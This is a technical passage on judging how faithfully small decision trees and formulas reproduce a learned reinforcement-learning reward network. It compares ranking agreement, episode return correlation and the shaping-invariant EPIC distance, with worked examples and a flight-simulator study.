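| Tree 1 | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Tree 2 | 8 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Tree 3 | 3 of 10 | 1.71 | −0.40 | 0.89 |

N's own log loss is 0.06. Tree 2 ranks first on every score and Tree 1 second, even though Tree 1 is equivalent to N and an agent trained to optimality on Tree 2 goes to the wrong state. So summing rewards along trajectories does not fix the problem with pointwise error.

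Which pairs each tree misses depends on the states in which the trajectories end. Tree 1 misses three pairs, reversing two and tying one, and in all three the trajectories end in different states. Only two of the ten pairs share an end state: A-C-C with A-B-C, and A-C-A with A-A-A. Tree 1 orders both as N does. Tree 2 misses only these two pairs, tying the first and reversing the second.

Fixing the end as well as the start leaves three two-step trajectories from A to C. N gives 17.1 to both A-A-C and A-B-C and 18.1 to A-C-C, so it strictly orders two of the three pairs.

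| | Strict pairs in N's order | τ-b | ERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree 2 | 0 of 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tree 3 | 1 of 2 | 0 | 0.71 |

Tree 1 is now perfect and Tree 2 is the worst of the three, below even Tree 3.

### When shaping drops out of a comparison

Shaping adds γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the return of a trajectory with T steps. If a second trajectory of the same length runs from u₀ to u_T, shaping changes the difference between their returns by

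γᵀ[Φ(s_T) − Φ(u_T)] − [Φ(s₀) − Φ(u₀)]

This is zero for every potential only if the two trajectories start in the same state and end in the same state. In the example, ending in A, B or C adds 0, 8.1 or 16.2 to a two-step return under N, while the task itself contributes at most 1.9, so the end state determines the result of nearly every comparison.

The end state's potential is multiplied by γᵀ, so with discounting it matters less in longer trajectories. This factor drops below 1% after 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and after 459 steps at γ = 0.99. For endless trajectories, only the start has to match. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) proves that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient, because some potential will reverse the order of any two sets of endless trajectories with different distributions of start states. Without discounting, the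 end state's potential keeps its full weight, so the end has to match however long the trajectories are.

Length also matters because, under Tree 2, a trajectory needs at least eleven steps for staying in A to give a higher return than going to C and staying there. Two-step clips therefore can't reveal the policy that Tree 2 makes optimal, even when they all share a start state.

Even with matched start states, ranking agreement can miss real differences between the surrogate and the network. Skalse and colleagues prove that changing the rewards for transitions the agent can never reach does not change the order of the possible trajectories. Ranking agreement in the original environment is therefore not enough if the surrogate must also describe the network in a changed environment, where the agent may reach those transitions.

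Gleave and colleagues show that ERC becomes meaningless when episodes start in a random state, as they do in most environments. In a slightly simplified version of their argument, endless trajectories start in either state X or state Y. Shaping any two rewards with a potential of c at X and 0 elsewhere lowers every return from X by c under both rewards and leaves the returns from Y unchanged. As c grows, the start state accounts for almost all the variation in both sets of returns, so their correlation approaches 1 and ERC approaches 0, however much the rewards disagree. If the second reward instead gets a potential of −c at X, its returns from X rise as the first reward's returns fall, and ERC approaches 1.

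Less extreme potentials can also distort the ERC when trajectories from different start states are pooled. If the agent in the three-state example starts in A, B or C with equal probability, and then either goes to C and stays or goes to A and stays, there are six endless trajectories. Over all six, Tree 1 has an ERC of 0.49 from N and Tree 2 has 0.52, which would suggest that the two trees are about equally faithful. When the ERC is computed separately for each start state, it is always 0 for Tree 1 and 1 for Tree 2.

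Gleave and colleagues met this problem with two hand-written rewards for PointMass, a task in which an agent moves along a line towards the origin. One gave reward only near the origin, and the other was a shaped version of it. The episode return correlation (ERC) distance between these equivalent rewards was 0.56, which the paper attributes to the random start states. Comparisons of a tree and a network by trajectory scores should therefore reset the simulator to the same start state for both trajectories in a pair, run long trajectories, and average the scores over many start states.

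### Ties, near-ties and unequal lengths

A small tree often gives two trajectories exactly the same return, which a reward network almost never does. Without discounting, a tree with two leaves can give a 20-step trajectory only 21 different returns, one for each possible number of steps in the first leaf, from 0 to 20. Two trajectories that stay in the same leaf throughout always tie.

Bewley and colleagues count a tie as an error. This is reasonable when the network scores the two trajectories very differently, because the surrogate has missed that difference, but it penalizes a tie as much as a reversal. Giving a tie half credit gives the same score, on average, as breaking ties at random. It seems clearest to report agreements, reversals and ties separately. On the first five trajectories, for example, Tree 1 orders seven pairs as N does, reverses two and ties one.

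The standard versions of τ give no credit for correctly predicted ties. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six items whose true scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One scorer ties the four zeros but swaps the last two items, so it gets 1 of the 15 pairs wrong. Another orders the untied pairs correctly but breaks every tie among the zeros, so it gets 6 wrong. Their τ-b values are nearly equal, at 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues recommend plain accuracy instead, which counts a pair as correct if it is in the right order or correctly tied. The two scorers' accuracies are 0.93 and 0.60.

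Using that accuracy with a network requires choosing how small a difference counts as a tie. If the returns are plain sums in the network's original units, the Bradley–Terry formula can guide the choice, since a difference of 0.1 corresponds to predicted choice probabilities of 52.5% and 47.5%. Otherwise, the tolerance can be a fraction of each reward's spread of returns. Reversing a near-tie is a less serious error than the 0-1 loss implies. For example, Tree 1 reverses A-B-C and A-C-A by only 0.1, which gives a log loss of 0.74, barely more than for a tie.

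Deutsch and colleagues also propose choosing the tolerance automatically to maximise the score, a method they designed for automatic scorers that rarely tie and human raters who often do. Here the tree is the scorer and ties often, while the network it is compared with rarely does. Tuning the network's tolerance to raise the tree's score would therefore discard the distinctions that the tree fails to reproduce. The tolerance should be set before anyone looks at the agreement.

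Averaging τ over start states can overstate agreement. When all the trajectories from one start state tie under the surrogate, τ-b is undefined there, and software commonly drops that group from the average. Deutsch and colleagues found that rounding a translation scorer's outputs into a few buckets greatly raised its average correlation with human ratings, because the hard cases became ties and were dropped. A small tree rounds a network's outputs in much the same way. Accuracy avoids this problem because it is always defined.

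A constant offset in reward no longer cancels when trajectories differ in length. An extra reward of 1 per step adds 5 more to the return of a 25-step episode than to that of a 20-step one, and training on clips of equal length doesn't determine that offset. Shaping doesn't cancel either, even if the trajectories have the same start and end. Under N, moving from A to C in a single step has a return of 19 and A-C-C has a return of 18.1, but under Tree 1 the returns are 1 and 1.9, which reverses the ranking.

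The simplest remedy is to compare only trajectories of equal length, but this is unsuitable if the agent can end an episode early, because the offset then affects what the agent learns. In Bewley and colleagues' landing task, an episode ends when the aircraft reaches the runway, and they shift all the rewards below zero so that the agent has no incentive to prolong the flight. A fidelity measure for such a task should compare whole episodes, scored with the rewards exactly as the agent will receive them. Dividing each return by the number of steps would remove the offset's effect on the ranking, but it would rank trajectories by average reward, which the agent doesn't maximise.

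### Reward trees in a flight simulator

Bewley and colleagues ran the most detailed test of these scores on trees, using three tasks in a simplified simulator of a fast jet. In Follow, the agent turns to fly in formation with another jet on a straight course. In Chase, it keeps up with a jet that turns at random, without dropping below an altitude of 50. In Land, it approaches a runway. Episodes lasted 20 steps in Follow and Chase and at most 25 in Land.

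A hand-written reward function, called an *oracle*, replaced the human judge and always labelled the trajectory with the higher return as better. The oracle for Follow is a weighted sum of three features, while the one for Land has 15 terms, including four penalties that switch on suddenly. The reward models had to learn which of 30 features were relevant.

Each run produced 200 trajectories and 1,000 preferences. After every episode, the oracle compared the new trajectory with randomly chosen earlier ones, the researchers updated the reward model, and the agent used the updated model to plan its next flight. The researchers did ten runs with each of three kinds of reward model. One was a neural network with three layers of 256 units, trained on the log loss, and the other two were trees of about 20 leaves. The *variance* tree chose its splits as an ordinary regression tree does, following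 Bewley and Lecue. The *0-1* tree chose the split that most reduced the number of wrongly predicted preferences.

Their headline score is the *oracle regret ratio*. All three returns in it come from the oracle's reward:

(agent using the oracle − agent using the learned reward) / (agent using the oracle − random policy)

A ratio of 0 means that the agent did as well with the learned reward as with the oracle, and 1 means that it did no better than random. The table gives the median of the ten runs, with the best run in brackets.

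| Task | Network | 0-1 tree | Variance tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

Some ratios are negative, meaning that the agent scored higher on the oracle's reward when it planned with the learned reward than when it planned with the oracle's. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards had better shaping. This is plausible because the planner looked only ten steps ahead and would have benefited from a reward that signals progress early.

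The networks had the lowest median regret in all three tasks, but the 0-1 trees predicted the oracle's preferences more accurately on Follow and Land. Choosing between the two by 0-1 loss on those tasks would have meant picking the reward that led to worse flying, much worse on Follow and slightly worse on Land. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023), a later account of the same experiments, concludes that learning a good policy and reproducing a set of preferences are not perfectly correlated problems.

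Part of the trees' advantage may come from how the models were trained and tested. The comparison used the same preferences the models were trained on, and the 0-1 trees' splits were chosen to predict those preferences correctly, while the networks minimised a different loss. Agreement and regret are also likely to differ in general, because the 0-1 loss counts every pair equally, including pairs of very poor flights. Regret depends on the trajectory the planner finds best, and overrating a single manoeuvre can lead the planner to a poor one.

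The researchers then compared all the models with the oracle on a separate set of 200 trajectories of mixed quality. They calculated the correlation between each model's rewards and the oracle's on single transitions, and Kendall's τ between their rankings of whole trajectories. On both measures, the 0-1 trees usually scored higher than the variance trees, and the networks scored slightly higher than the 0-1 trees or about the same. However, models that ranked trajectories about equally well could differ in how closely they matched the oracle's individual rewards.

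A reward of 10 on the last of 20 steps and a reward of 0.5 on every step give the same undiscounted total, so comparing complete flights cannot distinguish them. In one of the Chase trees, for example, leaf 13 held a single time step, which came from the eighth-best flight in the data. The tree's reward for that step reflected the quality of the whole flight, even though the other jet was far away at that moment. The leaf would mislead an engineer about the task, but the error would barely affect the ranking of the training flights.

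Kendall's τ roughly predicted regret. Bewley and colleagues mapped all 30 models for each task, placing models with similar rankings close together. Models further from the oracle tended to produce worse agents, but not consistently. The best 0-1 tree on Follow produced flights that looked almost identical to the network's, although their regret ratios differed.

These trees were learned from preferences, and every score above compares a tree or a network with the oracle; none compares a tree with a network. The gap between preference accuracy and regret should carry over to that comparison, because it doesn't depend on where the reference ranking comes from. The advantage of the 0-1 split over the variance split may not carry over, because Bewley and colleagues' variance trees were fitted using only an estimated value for each flight, spread evenly over its steps, whereas a surrogate can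 use the network's output for every transition. Someone fitting a surrogate could still try the 0-1 split, using the network in place of the oracle.

### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues used τ-b to help people who design rewards by hand. Their *trajectory alignment coefficient* is the τ-b between a person's ranking of some trajectories and the ranking by return under a proposed reward and discount. It is 1 when the two rankings are the same and −1 when they are opposite. The definition also applies to two reward functions, so a network's ranking can replace the person's, and a tree can replace the proposed reward.

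The coefficient can also compare rankings that include gambles between trajectories, which a reward function ranks by expected return. In one of the paper's examples, a car can drive safely for a return of 10, stay parked for 0, or crash for −50. Driving with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably choose to stay parked. The two rankings of these four options would then differ on one of six pairs, giving a coefficient of 0.67.

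The same example shows a limit of comparing single trajectories. Suppose a surrogate gives the crash −500 instead of −50. It still ranks driving, parking and crashing in the same order, so it agrees perfectly with the original on the three plain trajectories. But the gamble is now worth 9 − 50 = −41, so an agent trained on the surrogate would stay parked where an agent trained on the original would drive. In an environment with chance events, it's better to run each policy many times from the same start state and compare the average returns.

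In the first user study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world, where an agent has to find water before it can eat. They saw 12 trajectories supposedly ranked by an expert, though the ranking came from the task's own performance measure. They chose the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time when shown only the reward functions, 93% when also shown the coefficient, and 95% when shown the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. On a seven-point scale, they rated the mental workload 3.19, 1.96 and 1.83 in those three conditions. Two participants liked the condition with the coefficient alone least, complaining that a single number hid too much.

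*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports a harder test, in which another 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft. Agents trained on the final rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts if the designer had seen the coefficient, and in 20% if not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain because the groups had only six and five people. The control group could already see the returns of both trajectories in every pair, so the benefit apparently came from summarizing them in one score.

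People can rank only so many trajectories, so Muslimani and colleagues tested how far a small sample can be trusted. They scored 54 reward functions for the grid world on samples of different sizes, and compared each set of scores with the scores from 1,200 trajectories, again using Kendall's τ:

| Trajectories | Average correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
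| 25 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Twelve trajectories were enough for the user study, but an average correlation of 0.83 means that about one pair of reward functions in twelve would swap order. Someone comparing a tree with a network need not accept that error, because the network can score thousands of trajectories with very little computation. The sample also has to include different kinds of behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues drew theirs from agents at early, middle and late stages of training, all from one fixed start state so that shaping would not distort the ranking. However, their episodes stopped after 200 steps, so at their training discount of 0.99, about 13% of the final state's potential would have remained in the return.

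*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the coefficient to compare rewards learned by five methods with the true reward in three simulated movement tasks. The paper's own method scored highest on two tasks, with 0.72 and 0.63. On the third it scored 0.60, while an older method, PEBBLE, scored 0.88. If there were no ties, 0.60 and 0.88 mean that 80% and 94% of pairs were in the right order. These scores also compare learned rewards with a true one, so they don't provide a threshold for calling a tree faithful.

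Kendall's τ can also be adapted into a training loss for fitting surrogates. The coefficient itself has no useful gradient, because a small change in returns usually doesn't change the order. *Two Acts* therefore replaces the count of each pair with a smooth function, the hyperbolic tangent of the return difference, which levels off at −1 and 1. A pair that the model gets badly wrong then stops influencing the fit, whereas under the log loss it continues to influence it.

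The effect was large in one experiment with the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers learned a single weight, the reward for progress along the track. Under the log loss, a minority of pairs that the model couldn't fit cancelled out the rest, and the weight stalled at 0.5. With the new loss, the weight reached 7.0, and the resulting agents lapped about seven seconds faster. A short formula fitted to a network's rankings will also order some pairs incorrectly whatever its constants are, so the same change could help there.

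## EPIC, a distance that ignores shaping

Comparing trajectories that share a start and an end removes the effect of shaping, but it requires a simulator that can return to a chosen state. Gleave and colleagues instead remove the shaping from single transitions. Their distance, the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), first replaces each reward function with a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping, a step called *canonicalisation*. It then measures how well the two standard versions correlate. Neither step requires training an agent or knowing how the environment behaves.

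### The canonical reward

The canonical version of a reward R is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The lowercase letters are the transition to be scored. S and S′ are states drawn independently from the same distribution, and A is a randomly drawn action (not the state A of the three-state example). E is the average over these draws.

The formula is easier to read with one abbreviation. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s, with a random action and a random next state, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states. Then

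C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

So canonicalisation is a shaping with m as the potential, followed by a constant shift. It cancels any potential already in the reward, because m includes that potential with the opposite sign. If the potential of s rises by 5, the reward for every move out of s falls by 5, so m(s) also falls by 5, and subtracting m(s) adds the 5 back.

To check this term by term, suppose somebody shapes R with a potential Φ whose average over states is Φ̄. Each part of the canonical reward then changes by the amount shown:

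| Part of the canonical reward | What the shaping adds |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γE[R(s′, A, S′)] | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′) |
| −E[R(s, A, S′)] | −γΦ̄ + Φ(s) |
| −γE[R(S, A, S′)] | −γ²Φ̄ + γΦ̄ |

The right-hand column adds up to zero because Φ(s′), Φ(s) and the two averages each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The canonical reward is therefore the same with or without the shaping, for any potential and any distributions of the random draws.

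### From canonical rewards to a distance

EPIC is the *Pearson distance* between the two canonical rewards. If their correlation is ρ, the distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance runs from 0 for a perfect positive correlation to 1 for a perfect negative one. Positive scaling doesn't change the correlation, so neither of the two harmless changes, scaling and shaping, affects the distance. The square root makes small distances larger than the correlations might suggest. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5, and two uncorrelated rewards are 0.71 apart. A distance D corresponds to a correlation of ρ = 1 − 2D².

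Anyone who reports an EPIC distance has chosen three distributions:

- a distribution over states, for drawing S and S′;
- a distribution over actions, for drawing A;
- a distribution over transitions, called the *coverage distribution*, over which to compute the correlation.

The state and action distributions determine the averages that remove the shaping. The coverage distribution determines how much each disagreement counts.

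Shaping cancels whatever state and action distributions are used, but the choice of distributions still matters because an error on one transition affects others through m. If a surrogate gets the reward for one move out of s wrong, m(s) is wrong too, and so is the canonical reward of every move out of s. Gleave and colleagues calculate the most that an error on one move can change the adjustment to others. In the three-state example with uniform distributions, an error of 1 changes it by up to 0.43. With a hundred equally likely states, the change would be about 0.01. They recommend broad distributions so that no single transition has much influence.

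Some of the theory relies on EPIC being equal to half the ordinary L₂ distance between the two canonical rewards after each is scaled to length 1. Skalse and colleagues note in *STARC* that this equality holds only if the coverage distribution draws the state, action and next state independently, from the same distributions that canonicalisation uses. Gleave and colleagues allow the distributions to differ, and in their experiments the transitions came mostly from recorded behaviour, where the next state depends on the current one. Shaping still cancels in these cases, but some of the theoretical guarantees no longer hold.

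EPIC is a *pseudometric*, meaning it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but two different rewards can be at distance zero. By the triangle inequality, if a tree is 0.1 from its network, their distances from any third reward differ by at most 0.1. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models by their EPIC distances, interpreting one model from a group, and using the distances to bound how differently the others could behave. Similarly, one tree could describe several networks trained on the same data if the networks are close together.

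### Scoring the three-state example

With uniform distributions, m(s) is the average of the three rewards for leaving s. For N, these averages are 9.33 for A, −0.67 for B and −10.67 for C, and the overall average is −0.67. The canonical reward for moving from A to C is therefore

19 + 0.9 × (−10.67) − 9.33 − 0.9 × (−0.67) = 0.67

The move from C to A has the lowest reward under N, −20, but its canonical reward is only −0.33. Over all nine moves, the canonical reward turns out to depend only on the state the agent enters:

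| State entered | N | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| B | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1 |
| C | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

The potentials of 10 and 20 have gone, and anyone can see that N favours C and that Tree 2 favours A. The distances from N follow from the correlations between these columns:

| | R² | Raw correlation | Canonical correlation | EPIC distance | Regret under N |
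|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree 2 | 0.995 | 0.998 | −0.5 | 0.866 | 10 |
| Tree 3 | −0.07 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.707 | 10 |

EPIC reverses the verdict of the pointwise scores, putting Tree 1 at distance zero and Tree 2 furthest away.

Trees 2 and 3 have the same regret, but EPIC puts Tree 3 closer to N. The difference would affect an agent's behavior if state A became unavailable. An agent trained on Tree 3 would then go to its second choice, C, just as an agent trained on N would. Tree 2 gives B and C the same value, so an agent trained on it could go to either.

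EPIC also changes how one reads the error-versus-size curve from the section on pointwise error. These are the same trees, fitted to N's raw outputs by the usual greedy splitting:

| Leaves | R² | EPIC distance | Largest regret from any start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

R² improves with every leaf, but the EPIC distance and the policy both get worse between four leaves and five, because the fifth leaf improves the fit to the shaping and worsens the fit to the task. A large distance doesn't have to mean a wrong policy. The four-leaf tree's best policy is the right one, though only by a narrow margin. From B, the return under the tree is 40 for going to C and 39 for going by way of A.

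### When the distance is undefined or misleading

The canonical reward is zero everywhere for a surrogate with a single leaf and for one that is pure shaping, such as the formula 9x′ − 10x, which had an R² of 0.997. The Pearson correlation with a constant is undefined, because the calculation divides by the constant's standard deviation, which is zero. Gleave and colleagues' proof that the Pearson distance is a pseudometric assumes that neither variable is constant.

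Software may fail to flag this. Rounding errors can leave tiny differences between canonical values that should all be zero, and the program will then calculate a correlation from those errors. One safeguard is to divide the standard deviation of the surrogate's canonical reward by that of its raw reward. If the ratio is close to zero, the surrogate contains no task, and it is better to report that than an EPIC distance.

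Replacing the undefined value by convention can also mislead. If a zero reward is left at zero in the formula that scales rewards to length 1, as Skalse and colleagues do when defining their own distances, a blank surrogate is 0.5 from every other reward. It would then score better than Tree 3, even though Tree 3 has the right second choice.

EPIC also ignores any constant added to every reward, which is misleading when an agent can end an episode early. In Bewley and colleagues' landing task, a surrogate that differed from the network only by a constant would have an EPIC distance of zero, but an agent trained on it might still learn to stay in the air. Such tasks need a comparison of whole episodes as well as EPIC.

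### Estimating the distance from samples

With more than a handful of states, nobody can average over all of them. Gleave and colleagues estimate the distance from two batches of samples:

1. Draw a batch of transitions (s, a, s′) from the coverage distribution.
2. Draw a second batch of M pairs, each with a state x and an action u, from the state and action distributions.
3. For each transition in the first batch, compute R(s, a, s′) + (γ/M) Σ R(s′, u, x) − (1/M) Σ R(s, u, x), where the sums run over the second batch.
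4. Do this for both rewards, calculate the correlation over the first batch, and convert it to a distance.

The estimate leaves out the last term of the canonical reward because that term is the same for every transition and so can't affect the correlation. The main experiments in the EPIC paper used 32,768 samples in each batch. This requires many reward evaluations because their number grows with the product of the two batch sizes.

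Reusing the same second batch for every transition is important because shaping then adds the same amount, (γ² − γ) times the batch's average potential, to every canonical reward. Adding a constant doesn't change the correlation, so shaping has no effect on the estimate, even if the batch is small. In the three-state example, a batch containing only state A is enough to recover the reward of 1 for entering C. With a fresh batch for each transition, the added amount would vary, and a strongly shaped network would look noisy.

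The procedure assumes that one can evaluate the reward on any transition, including the combinations in step 3 that never occurred in the data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) analyses the case where the rewards are known only for a sample of transitions. The leftover shaping is constant and harmless if the sample contains every transition the averages need, but all of the shaping remains if the sample contains no moves out of s or s′, because the averages that should remove it are missing. A tree and a network can both score any transition one can write down, so this problem mostly arises when the rewards come from a stored table, or when the network's inputs are camera images that nobody can produce for made-up transitions.

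For some rewards the whole procedure reduces to something simpler. If a reward depends only on the next state, m is the same for every state, and canonicalisation merely subtracts the average. EPIC is then the Pearson distance between the raw rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to compare learned rewards with true ones that are 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere. The same arithmetic applies to a two-leaf tree, if both the tree and the network look only at the next state. Their correlation is

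ρ = (μ₁ − μ₀) × √(p(1 − p)) / σ

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the network's average outputs in the tree's higher and lower leaves, p is the share of transitions in the higher leaf, and σ is the standard deviation of the network's outputs. An engineer can read from this how well the split separates what the network rewards from what it doesn't.

Canonicalisation turns a reward that depends only on the *current* state into a reward for entering that state, multiplied by γ. The two-leaf tree in the table above rewards every step that starts in A. Under EPIC, this is equivalent to rewarding every step that ends in A, so the tree is the same distance from N as Tree 2.

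### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If the optimal policy for R₁ is run alongside the optimal policy for R₂, and both are scored under R₁, the difference in return is at most

16 × K × ‖R₁‖₂ × D / (1 − γ)

D is the EPIC distance, and ‖R₁‖₂ is the square root of the average squared reward over the coverage distribution. K measures how well that distribution covers the agents' behavior. At every time step, a transition can be at most K times as likely under either optimal policy as under the coverage distribution. The bound holds for any dynamics that satisfy this condition.

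The proof first bounds regret in terms of pointwise error. If two rewards differ by an average of δ per transition over the coverage distribution, replacing one with the other changes the return of either optimal policy by at most Kδ/(1 − γ). Applying this to both policies shows that the regret is at most 2Kδ/(1 − γ). Gleave and colleagues apply this bound to the canonical rewards scaled to length 1, which differ by at most 2D on average. Undoing the scaling multiplies the bound by up to 4‖R₁‖₂, which gives the constant 16.

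For the three-state example, uniform coverage gives each move a probability of 1/9. An agent that has settled in C makes the move from C to C with certainty, so K is 9. The norm of the unshaped reward is √(1/3), or 0.577, and the bound is

16 × 9 × 0.577 × D / 0.1 ≈ 831 × D

For Tree 2, the bound allows a regret of up to 720, but the most an agent can lose in this environment is 10. Using N's own norm of 11.3, which the shaping inflates, raises the bound to about 16,250 × D, even though N and its unshaped version have the same regrets. Stopping one step earlier in the proof and using the norm of the canonical reward directly lowers the bound to about 170 × D. Even then, the bound is below the maximum loss of 10 only when D is below 0.059, which requires a correlation above 0.993.

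The bound is therefore practically worthless for predicting regret here, and K would be far larger in a real task with thousands of states. The bound does guarantee that regret goes to zero as the EPIC distance does. Mean absolute error offers the same guarantee, because the simpler fact above applies to it directly. It limits the regret of Tree 2 to 120, but it allows a regret of 1,580 for Tree 1, while EPIC correctly gives zero. EPIC's advantage is that the guarantee can hold for a surrogate that doesn't copy the shaping.

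In continuous environments, an optimal policy may visit only a thin slice of the possible transitions, and two rewards could differ on that slice without affecting the distance. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that both rewards are Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the transition can produce only a proportionally small change in the reward. A smooth formula or a tree with soft branches can satisfy this assumption, but an ordinary regression tree violates it because its output jumps at the boundary between two leaves.

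Skalse and colleagues object that the loss should be judged relative to the range of returns available in the environment, not the norm of the reward, and they prove that EPIC does not bound the loss relative to that range. The norm can be very large even when all policies earn almost the same return, so a loss that is tiny relative to the norm may still be most of the range of returns.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions, and found a correlation of 0.778 between EPIC distance and regret. Gleave and colleagues found that a low EPIC distance from the true reward usually went with good behaviour in a maze task, except for one reward they had designed to fool the measure. Neither experiment compared a tree with a network, so the results support using EPIC to rank candidate surrogates more than they support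 any particular cut-off distance.

### Tests on hand-written rewards

The cleanest test of a distance that ignores shaping is a pair of rewards known to be equivalent. Gleave and colleagues used the sparse PointMass reward and its shaped version, and made a second equivalent pair by adding an acceleration penalty to both. They collected the transitions from an agent acting at random.

EPIC put the rewards in each equivalent pair less than 0.001 apart, whereas ERC had put one of the pairs 0.56 apart.

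The EPIC paper also tested an alternative that removes shaping by search, the *Nearest Point in Equivalence Class* (NPEC). To compare R₁ with R₂, NPEC searches all the rewards equivalent to R₁ for the one closest to R₂ in pointwise distance. It then divides that distance by the distance from R₂ to the nearest pure shaping reward, which is the closest a surrogate with no information about the task could get. The result lies between 0 and 1 if the search succeeds.

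In PointMass, NPEC gave a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent reward functions. The true distance is 0, so all of the 0.58 is search error. NPEC uses gradient descent to fit a scale, a constant and a neural network for the potential, and it may not find the best combination. The numerator and denominator can then both be too large, so the ratio can be too high or too low. On two simulated robots, NPEC distances often exceeded their theoretical maximum of 1.

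NPEC has drawbacks even when the search is exact. It isn't symmetric, so the distance from the tree to the network can differ from the distance from the network to the tree. It also tends to give all bad surrogates the same score. In the three-state example, with squared distance, NPEC is 0 for Tree 1 and 1 for both Tree 2 and Tree 3. When a surrogate's canonical reward has no positive correlation with N's, the search minimizes the distance by scaling the surrogate towards zero, so the score doesn't depend on how wrong the surrogate was. Gleave and colleagues saw this in a small grid world, where one reward had NPEC distances between 0.98 and 1 from all the others, while its EPIC distances ranged from 0.66 to 1.

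EPIC wasn't always better. In Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, some reward functions encouraged running and others backflips, each in one of two directions. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between every running reward and every backflipping reward, as if they were unrelated. ERC gave lower distances to pairs that favoured the same direction, a real similarity that is visible over whole episodes.

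Path and Cliff, a second hand-written pair of rewards, show that EPIC can separate rewards that an ordinary test of behaviour would not. Both are defined on a three-by-three grid. If every move succeeds, they have the same optimal policy, which follows the middle row. If the agent may slip in a wrong direction, the optimal policy under Cliff uses the top row instead, which incurs a penalty of 1 but avoids squares where a slip would bring a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.85.

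A small tree could easily make this kind of mistake. With few leaves, it might learn which squares the network rewards but give similar values to a slightly bad square and a disastrous one. Agents trained on the tree and on the network would behave identically in a simulator without slips. A distance of 0.27 is then a useful warning if the agent will later work somewhere less predictable, but it overstates the problem if the environment is certain not to change.

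### Removing the shaping before fitting

The surrogates scored with EPIC so far were fitted to raw outputs, but canonicalisation can also improve the fitting. If an engineer canonicalises N and then fits a tree to the canonical values, the greedy algorithm splits first on whether the next state is C. The resulting tree has two leaves, no error and an EPIC distance of zero. A tree fitted to the raw outputs needed nine leaves to achieve this.

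For a formula, one can also include EPIC in the loss and adjust the constants to minimize it. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) does something similar for learned rewards, adding a term based on the EPIC distance between rewards to its training loss. A surrogate fitted by EPIC alone would have an arbitrary scale and offset, so its values would need rescaling before they could be compared with the network's.

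The canonical reward isn't always the easiest version to read, though. Suppose a network gives 1 for the move from A to C and 0 for every other move. A tree needs three leaves to represent this reward, but five to represent the canonical version, which has five different values because the averages spread the single reward over other moves. Canonicalisation produces a version that is easy to compute, regardless of how easy it is to read.

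Jenner and Gleave search for a readable version directly. They represent the potential with a neural network and train it by gradient descent to minimize a penalty on the shaped reward. The method needs only the reward network's outputs. They try two kinds of penalty. One is low when most rewards are near zero, so a reader has only a few transitions to look at. The other is low when the reward changes little from one step to the next, so a reader can follow the trend. Since no single penalty captures readability, they suggest running several searches and showing people all the results.

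In their grid-world tests, the search recovered a simple goal reward. A second reward favoured a diagonal path to the goal, which shaping hid almost completely, and the search made it visible again. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, they trained reward networks on simulated preferences. In one version, they shaped the true reward before generating the preferences, to imitate people who reward progress. The search made that network's reward much simpler, though still noisy. The same search on shaped copies of the true reward didn't produce this noise, which supports their view that the noise comes from errors in the network.

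This makes the search a good step before distillation. It finds an *equivalent* reward that may still be complicated, and a small tree then approximates that reward. Any remaining EPIC distance comes from the tree alone. Jenner and Gleave plotted their simplified rewards rather than fitting trees to them, so it is an open question how well the combination works on a real network.

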